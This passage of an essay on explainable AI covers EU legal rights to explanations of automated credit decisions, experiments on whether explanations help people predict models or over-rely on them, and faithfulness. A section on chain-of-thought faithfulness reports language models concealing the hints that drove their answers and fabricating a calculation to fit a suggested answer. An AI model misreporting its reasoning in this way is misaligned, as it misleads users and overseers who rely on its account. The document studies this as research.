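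An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give a woman "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated assessment of her credit. The court that had to enforce this decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company must do in practice. According to Data Protection Hub's summary, the Court answered that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it used but does not have to disclose the algorithm. The heading of the Court's German press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to follow the automated decision and challenge it.

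The Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it has to show that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

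In Buchholz's terms, the stakeholder is the person affected, the topic is how the company used her data to reach the result, and the goal is to understand and challenge the decision. The list of weights that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation would therefore fail the legal test. Counterfactuals suit this goal well. They are weakest as advice on how to get a better decision later, which the Court did not ask for.

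Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, so it would cover the bank's network.

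Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it appears to apply already. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems like the bank's as 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 has not changed.

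It may not help Dana yet, however, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The bank could argue that it owes her no explanation under the AI Act until December 2027. Until then, it is safer for her to rely on the GDPR, provided that the decision to refuse her was automated.

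## Testing whether an explanation improves a person's understanding of a model

Suppose the bank sends Dana a short, plain account of why its network refused her. A court can check that the account is short and plain, but reading it won't reveal whether Dana has understood it. Someone has to test her. XAI researchers often do this by asking people to predict a model's outputs, some with the help of explanations and some without. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

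$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

The second term is needed because people can often predict a model's output without an explanation. For example, anyone would guess that a bank's network will refuse an unemployed applicant with large debts.

Things other than understanding can also raise $G$. Many explanations give the output away. A LIME explanation of Dana's refusal would normally include her predicted score, and anyone who can read "0.38" can predict a refusal. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that three earlier studies had tested people on the same cases that the explanations were about. Careful experiments now use some or all of these controls:

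1. People study some cases with explanations, and then predict the outputs for new cases with the outputs and explanations hidden.
2. The model is wrong in half of the test cases. Otherwise people could do well by working out the right answer and assuming that the model will get it too.
3. People also predict what the model will do with an altered version of a case. They can look at the explanation of the original case, since it doesn't state the output for the altered one.
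4. Another group gets a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. This shows whether people do better just because they have more to look at.

Suppose the bank tests 200 of its loan officers. Half study past applications with explanations, and the other half study them without. Each officer then predicts the network's decision on 20 new applications of a familiar kind and on 20 applications in which someone has changed one input, such as the applicant's debts.

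| Test cases | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Altered | 55% | 56% | 1 point |

Officers can reach 60% from examples and common sense, when tossing a coin would get them 50%. The 12-point gain shows that the explanations helped them recognize the applications that the network refuses. The 55% shows that the altered cases were harder to begin with. A gain of one point on 2,000 predictions per group could easily be chance, so there is no evidence that the officers learned to predict what happens when an input changes. Hitchcock and Woodward emphasized that ability, and Dana needs it to know whether paying off a debt would help. If a placebo group scored 69% on the familiar cases, only 3 of the 12 points would come from the content of the explanations.

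### Early experiments on prediction

Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 cases and predicted a network's outputs for new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. A second test used altered cases.

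The experiment compared five explanation methods using 2,166 responses, but only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 points, from an average of 71%. A method that shows people the most similar example the model has learned raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. Both gains are uncertain by about 9 points either way, and chance alone would produce about one such result among the twenty comparisons that Hase and Bansal report.

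One of the failures shows why altered cases are hard. The network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and one method gave that word as the condition for the rating. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes, and the network rated it negative. The explanation didn't help because it only covered reviews containing "bittersweet". Even with explanations, students got this case right in only 7 of 13 attempts.

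In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. They put each person in only one condition, since people who repeat a test may improve through practice. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. The placebo highlighted parts of the image that stand out to the eye, without using the model.

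In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. After three short training sessions, people who had seen the most useful kind of heatmap predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people without explanations and 61% for the placebo group. Heatmaps also helped, but less, with a network that distinguished two families of leaves. They did not help with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

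Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. People can predict the husky network's output once they know it looks at the background. But knowing that a network looks at a fox's ears helps little if both species have similar ears and the heatmap doesn't show which feature of the ears matters.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

An explanation could help a loan officer in at least four ways:

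- She can predict what the network will do.
- She can tell when it has made a mistake.
- She makes better lending decisions with its advice.
- She feels that she understands it.

One might expect these to improve together, but experiments show that they often don't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 1,250 people to estimate apartment prices in New York City, most of them with the help of a model. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only its predicted prices. For all but one of the test apartments, the predicted price was the same in every version.

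People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the prices it would give. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting a serious mistake. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't.

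Three more experiments brought the total to 3,800 participants. In one, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, a message pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People had probably overlooked the odd layout because they were focusing on the formula. If so, this is a problem of attention that designers can address.

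### Deciding with an AI's help

By 2020 many studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand it.

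Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. In none of the three tasks did adding explanations significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

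On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the overall scores don't show these opposite effects. Researchers call the second effect over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when one should reject it. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes there for themselves.

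People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. For the beer reviews, 53% of participants found explanations written by an expert useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own, but the expert's explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the model's output correctly.

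More recent work has not changed this picture much. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People did better with an AI and explanations than with no help, but explanations added little to the AI's advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so the true benefit may be smaller still. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heatmaps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

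An average close to zero can also come from effects that cancel out. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this transparency in itself went with fewer cases of people giving up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. But it also went with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, and both went with more of these errors. The experiment varied only whether people saw explanations and measured trust and responsibility without varying them, so the evidence that these two cause over-reliance is weaker.

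### When a language model explains itself

Heatmaps look technical and may puzzle people, whereas language models write fluent explanations that almost anyone can follow. This could make the models' explanations more useful or just more persuasive.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help people predict its behavior. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

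Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but a gain of two points in a group this small is weak evidence. The rise in confidence is much more striking and resembles Rozenblit and Keil's illusion of explanatory depth. Explanations did help when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible but irrelevant detail led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

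*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on a different task, spotting errors. High school graduates saw problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of them too hard for the participants to solve, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one of the following: the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

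| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

The last column shows that people were most likely to feel they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read the one-sided argument. A different model had written that argument afterwards to defend the answer. People who read it also accepted the most wrong answers.

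People who read the full trace and people who read the two-sided explanations both accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and both groups were 60% accurate overall. These figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanations seem preferable where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, since people accepted fewer wrong answers with them. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from the group that saw no explanation could be chance.

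Other studies suggest that explanations make people rely more on AI in general. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its correct and its incorrect answers. Giving sources, or showing inconsistencies in an explanation, reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that several methods of discouraging over-reliance have reduced it without making people's reliance more appropriate.

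It may matter whether people understand the model or only feel that they do. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied a chatbot that explains another AI's advice. People's greater trust and greater sense of understanding partly accounted for their over-reliance on the AI, but people who did better on an objective test of which inputs mattered seemed to rely on it more appropriately. These findings are correlational, but they are some of the better evidence that improving people's actual understanding is worthwhile.

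GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 are now old models. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so accepting their answers blindly should do less harm on average, but having fewer mistakes may also make the remaining ones harder for people to notice.

### Prediction and understanding

The simulatability gain is a good measure of understanding only if people who can predict a model also understand it. Suppose a loan officer notices that the bank's network refuses most applicants from one postcode. She may predict its decisions well even if the network doesn't use postcodes and is responding to debts, which happen to be higher there. Similarly, someone can predict storms with a barometer without understanding what causes them.

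Colin and colleagues recognize one form of this problem. They imagine a heatmap that simply encodes the network's output, so that people who learned the code could predict every output without learning anything about how the network works. Hiding explanations during the test prevents this, but it would not reveal the error of the officer who relies on postcodes. Testing her on altered cases would, because she would predict that changing only the postcode changes the output, when in fact the output would stay the same.

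Colin and colleagues argue that the right test is whether a person can predict the model's output. They say people call a simple linear formula interpretable because they can see how it works well enough to predict its output. If someone can work out a model's rules from past cases and apply them correctly to new ones, it is fair to say they understand those rules. Colin and colleagues add that an explanation can't score well on this test just because people like it, as it could on a questionnaire.

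This is a good defence if the aim is to predict what the model will do, but a weaker one if the aim is to judge whether the model is right. Anyone with a calculator could have predicted the apartment formula's output exactly without noticing that it was absurd to add $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. *Justified or Just Convincing?* treats the ability to judge whether an answer is correct as a separate thing to measure, because users usually have to make that judgement.

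People can also understand something about a model without being able to predict it. A chess player may know that an engine searches for winning moves and how it compares them, but she can't predict every move unless she plays as well as the engine does. The same is true of any model much better than its users at a task, so a low score on the prediction test is weak evidence that they have understood nothing.

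### Replacing people with another AI

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this method and cites earlier evidence that simulatability scores are higher for explanations that people judge more useful. That evidence is weak support for replacing people with a model, because such judgments poorly matched people's performance in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

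Hong and Roth directly compared AI judges with human volunteers. Explanations improved the predictions of a weaker AI judge by about 30 points on average, those of a stronger one by about 15, and those of the volunteers by 2. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions.

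Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, investigated why AI stand-ins can give misleading results. They asked language models to predict how smaller models would classify texts, for instance by profession or emotion. On several sets of texts, these stand-ins scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the smaller model's outputs. The smaller model was wrong in half of the test cases, so a stand-in that always classified the texts correctly would have scored only 50%. A stand-in that scored 70% must have matched at least 40% of the smaller model's errors. The stand-ins were mostly classifying the texts themselves, and their mistakes often coincided with the smaller model's.

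One remedy is to replace the names of the classes with labels like "Class_0", so that a stand-in has to learn what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score well by giving away the names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only gave away the names, for example by linking Class_0 with the word "surgeon". It beat every real explanation they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the smaller model worked.

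Defenders of AI stand-ins can point out that Poché and colleagues found small, statistically significant gains from real explanations, and that three of the four language models they tested gave similar results. These defenders recommend keeping the method but using several stand-ins, testing more cases that the smaller model gets wrong, and adding the give-away explanation as a check. With these precautions, a stand-in might be a cheap way to discard bad explanations. It cannot show that Dana would understand the good ones, because she doesn't start with the background information a language model has.

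### From one group of people to another

Results from one group of people may also not apply to another. Hase and Bansal chose students who had studied computing or statistics because the explanations involved probabilities, so LIME's 11-point gain may not carry over to loan applicants. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

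Palod and colleagues' results suggest that prior knowledge can reverse the effect of reading arguments on both sides. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for those who read the arguments. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given more time, those who saw only the answer were right 47% of the time, compared with 64% for those who read the arguments. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that arguments against a right answer could confuse someone who already knew it was right.

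Whether people enjoy thinking hard may matter less. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports no significant difference in accuracy between people who do and people who don't. The researchers had expected a difference, and suggest that the difficulty of the task may have outweighed the trait's effect.

A defender of the measure can accept that the gain varies with what people already know, because the epistemic conception predicts this. On Gärdenfors's theory, the news about the pump explained a great deal to Anna and nothing to Carla. Evaluators can handle this variation by repeating the test with each group that will use the explanations. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method on one of their tasks at about $50, so a bank could afford to test applicants, loan officers and auditors separately.

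## When a convincing explanation does not match the model

The main objection to judging explanations by what they do for people is that an explanation could pass all of the bank's tests and still be wrong about how the network reached its decisions. Applicants, loan officers and auditors could all find it clear and predict the network's decisions better after reading it. The objection has the same form as Kitcher and Salmon's horoscope objection to van Fraassen.

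XAI researchers usually discuss the problem in terms of plausibility and faithfulness. Both words were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the now-standard contrast between them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the process that led to the model's output.

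An explanation can be convincing without matching the model, and vice versa. For example, developers can train a program to explain a model's outputs by training it on explanations written by people. The program learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in the training makes its explanations match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't match the model. The judge may take the explanation for the model's real reasoning and base a legal decision on it.

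Unfaithful explanations can improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user who accepts only the answers with sensible-looking highlights would catch every mistake. But the highlighted words played no part in producing the answers, so the user would have a false belief about how the model reached each one.

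Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation or on how well they perform with it. If people could recognize a faithful explanation by reading it, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. One alternative is to delete the words an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as something the explainer wants, not as a property of the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue. For example, the bank would like Dana to accept its refusal whether or not she understands it.

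### How a language model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

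The researchers also traced the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They found two paths that run in parallel:

- **Rough size:** Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

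The model combines the two results to get 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

Someone who believed the model's description would correctly predict its answer to this sum and any other it gets right. Testing simulatability on ordinary sums would therefore not expose the error, but changing the model's internal activity could. Suppose researchers replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 with features for adding 1 and 1. If the model used the school method, it should now answer 82, because there would be nothing to carry and 3 plus 5 is 8. If it uses the parallel paths, it should answer 92, because one path would still put the sum near 92 and the other would now make the last digit 2.

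The researchers made a similar change while the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. To predict the year, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, using the same features for 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced these with features for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the last-digit features affect the answer, but it doesn't rule out carrying.

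Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The addition case also undermines this assumption, because the school method and the parallel paths reach the same sums in different ways.

Whether the model's explanation was bad depends on the question. It correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, which is what a child doing homework needs to know, but not why the model output "95", which is what the researchers were asking.

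### Whether models mention the hints they use

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that chains of thought can leave out what decided the answer. In one test, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" on new questions more often, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons.

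Anthropic ran similar tests on two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in 2025. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes how researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switches to the hinted answer after seeing the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

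According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint 39% of the time and Claude 25%. On potentially harmful prompts, the figures fell to 29% and 20%. Someone checking an answer needs to know whether it came from a hint, and most of these chains of thought omitted that. These results do not show that everything else in the chains of thought was false.

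The exact percentages are uncertain. When researchers repeated the tests on thirty models in 2026, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had found, and disclosed them more often. Part of the difference may come from the AI model used to judge whether a chain of thought discloses the hint, since an older and a newer judge gave clearly different results for the same texts. All thirty models still followed some hints. When they followed a hint, they were more likely to disclose it if it was wrong. Failing to disclose a hint should do less harm when it led to a right answer. The newest models are harder to test because users see only a summary of their reasoning.

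A chain of thought can also describe steps the model never performed. Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate, and suggested a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8, which its text presented as the result of a calculation. Researchers traced the model's features and saw that it had not calculated the cosine. When they suggested a different final answer, the model changed the invented cosine to fit it.

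Language models can also give convincing but wrong explanations of things other than their own outputs. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested models on two engineering tasks, optimizing compilers and tuning the settings used to train other models. On the task where the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, their actions often worked although they were wrong about why. On the other task, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so coherence did not indicate whether a model had found the cause or could act on it.

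### The rationalization objection

Some critics think that methods like LIME, which explain a network after the fact, produce only rationalizations. Boris Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" in 2021 and said that they lead to "ersatz understanding". The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of the objection:

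1. The explanation consists of a model that does not compute the same function as the original.
2. This model does not represent the original with perfect accuracy.
3. If both of these things are true of an explanation, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So explanations of this kind do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME's formula for Dana's case is a weighted sum, unlike the network's computation, and slightly underestimates the income she needs. If a simple model matched the network perfectly, the bank could use the simple model instead.

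He rejects the third premise, because it would also count against much of science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules do not attract one another, but it still helps students understand how pressure depends on volume and temperature. Fleisher's other example is a model of vampire bats, which feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve by treating it as a repeated game between two bats, in which a bat benefits from sharing if the other returns the favour. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. These assumptions let biologists isolate the benefits of returning favours from the many other things that affect bats' survival.

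Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies are useful in the same ways. A weighted sum is simple enough to understand. LIME gives minor inputs a weight of zero, which shows that they made no important difference. It also concentrates on small changes to the application, the ones Dana is most likely to be able to make.

### Which inaccuracies matter

Fleisher's reply shows that an inaccurate explanation can still provide understanding, but it does not show that any particular inaccuracy is harmless. Whether an inaccuracy is harmless depends on what the person wants to know. It is harmless for a given purpose if correcting it would not change what the person ought to conclude or do.

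Suppose the bank's network lowers the scores of people from certain postcodes, but only if they earn less than €25,000. Dana earns €35,000, and LIME relies mainly on applications similar to hers, so it gives her postcode a weight of zero. This does her no harm, because her postcode didn't affect her score. But the auditor would miss what may be unlawful discrimination if she read the zero as a fact about the network in general.

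This example also shows how LIME differs from the gas law. Fleisher borrows from Strevens and the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that users can learn what to ignore from an obviously false assumption. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so when the gas law omits this attraction, they understand that it makes little difference in the cases the law covers. Dana lacks this kind of background knowledge. If she reads that her postcode had no influence, she will take it literally, because that is what she would expect from a law-abiding bank.

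Naming the wrong factor is more serious. Suppose Dana's postcode did cause her refusal, but the bank tells her it was her income. Like the loan officer who relied on postcodes, she might still predict the network's decisions fairly well, but she would not know that she had grounds for a complaint. Fleisher agrees that this would be unacceptable, because he thinks people are owed the actual reasons for decisions like this.

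Such errors can also be deliberate. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME can be fooled, because the altered copies it uses often don't look like real applications. A dishonest bank could build a system that uses postcodes to score real applications but ignores them when it recognizes an altered copy.

Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most, and that successful uses of XAI may still be rare. He responds to the worry that nobody can tell whether an explanation is right by saying that scientists are in much the same position, since they also depend on imperfect models to understand things like the evolution of bats. The bank is in a better position than the biologists because it can change Dana's postcode, run the network again and see whether the output changes, so it has little excuse for not checking the explanation.

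Jacovi and Goldberg hold a similar view. They think that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and that researchers waste effort by proving this for one method after another. They would prefer them to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Dana and the auditor need this information because a method could be faithful enough for applications like Dana's but not for those from people on low incomes.

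### Looking for causes inside the model

The addition case comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to identify the internal parts and steps causing a model's outputs. Its explanations are the kind Salmon wanted, because they describe the causes of an output whether or not anyone could have expected it. In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defined the field as producing explanations that are "ontic", causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

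Researchers can test these explanations by changing the supposed cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas become active before the model answers "Austin". When researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

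But the features come from a "replacement model", not directly from the original. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains that researchers train this more interpretable model to imitate parts of the original, then trace the steps in the replacement. The first two premises of the rationalization objection therefore apply here too. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement to the organisms that biologists study in place of the ones they want to understand. They accept that the Dallas test reduces the problem, because researchers look for the effect in the original model's answer. LIME also checks its formula against the original, but it changes only the inputs, so it can't show which internal steps led to the output.

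Even a faithful account of the causes has to be made understandable to someone. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers have to decide what each feature represents, group similar ones and leave out most of the rest. The description of the two paths for addition came from such choices. Without these choices, the researchers would have had a huge diagram hardly more helpful than a list of weights.

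Other choices might have led to a different description. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that they add by manipulating these helices. Experiments that changed the models' internal activity supported this. The finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's because it concerns different models. But both descriptions could also fit a single mechanism in the same model, and the better one would then depend on what someone wanted to know.

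*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Scientists usually expect an explanation to be both accurate and intelligible, but there may be no short, intelligible description of what a neural network does. The addition case shows that short and fairly accurate descriptions are sometimes available, but adding two numbers is one of the simplest things language models do.

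A method that Anthropic introduced in 2026, the natural language autoencoder, tries to automate the step from internal activity to plain English. One copy of the model turns an activation (a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point) into a short description. Another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, their score is

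$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the reconstructions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than using the average every time. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true or explains what the activation does. A number plate similarly identifies a car without describing its engine. According to some descriptions, for example, the model believes it is being tested. Experiments confirm that something inside the model differs between tests and normal use, but that difference might only be a response to the tests' artificial wording.

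This is a good objection to relying on the score, but it is less damaging to Anthropic's main findings, which other methods also supported. In one experiment, according to a description, the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. So the description had captured something that affected the output, though Šekrst and Geld would say it is still unclear whether "planning" is the right word for it.

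### The case for moving beyond XAI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think that the attempt to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact has failed, and that reforming it could make things worse. One of their arguments is that if a simpler model used to explain an opaque one were completely faithful to it, the original would not be opaque and would need no separate explanation. The simpler model must therefore be unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

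They propose to replace this approach with four kinds of work:

- experts test and certify AI systems' outputs, without having to explain them
- researchers develop better scientific foundations for AI
- developers adapt systems to the needs of particular groups of users
- specialists study models' internal workings, without claiming that this explains anything about the world outside the model

The faithfulness argument proves less than Afroogh and colleagues suggest. It shows that after-the-fact explanations are imperfect, which Fleisher accepts. But researchers can often find out where an explanation is inaccurate and whether the inaccuracy matters for a given purpose.

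Their case for certification is stronger. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which can come from feeling that one understands a system, from reliance based on consistent and verifiable results. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Similarly, a hospital could reasonably rely on the mammogram network if there were good evidence of its accuracy, which would be a better reason than a convincing heatmap. But certification would not help Dana. Even if she knew that the bank's network was right about 99% of applicants, she still wouldn't know whether a clerk had entered her income incorrectly.
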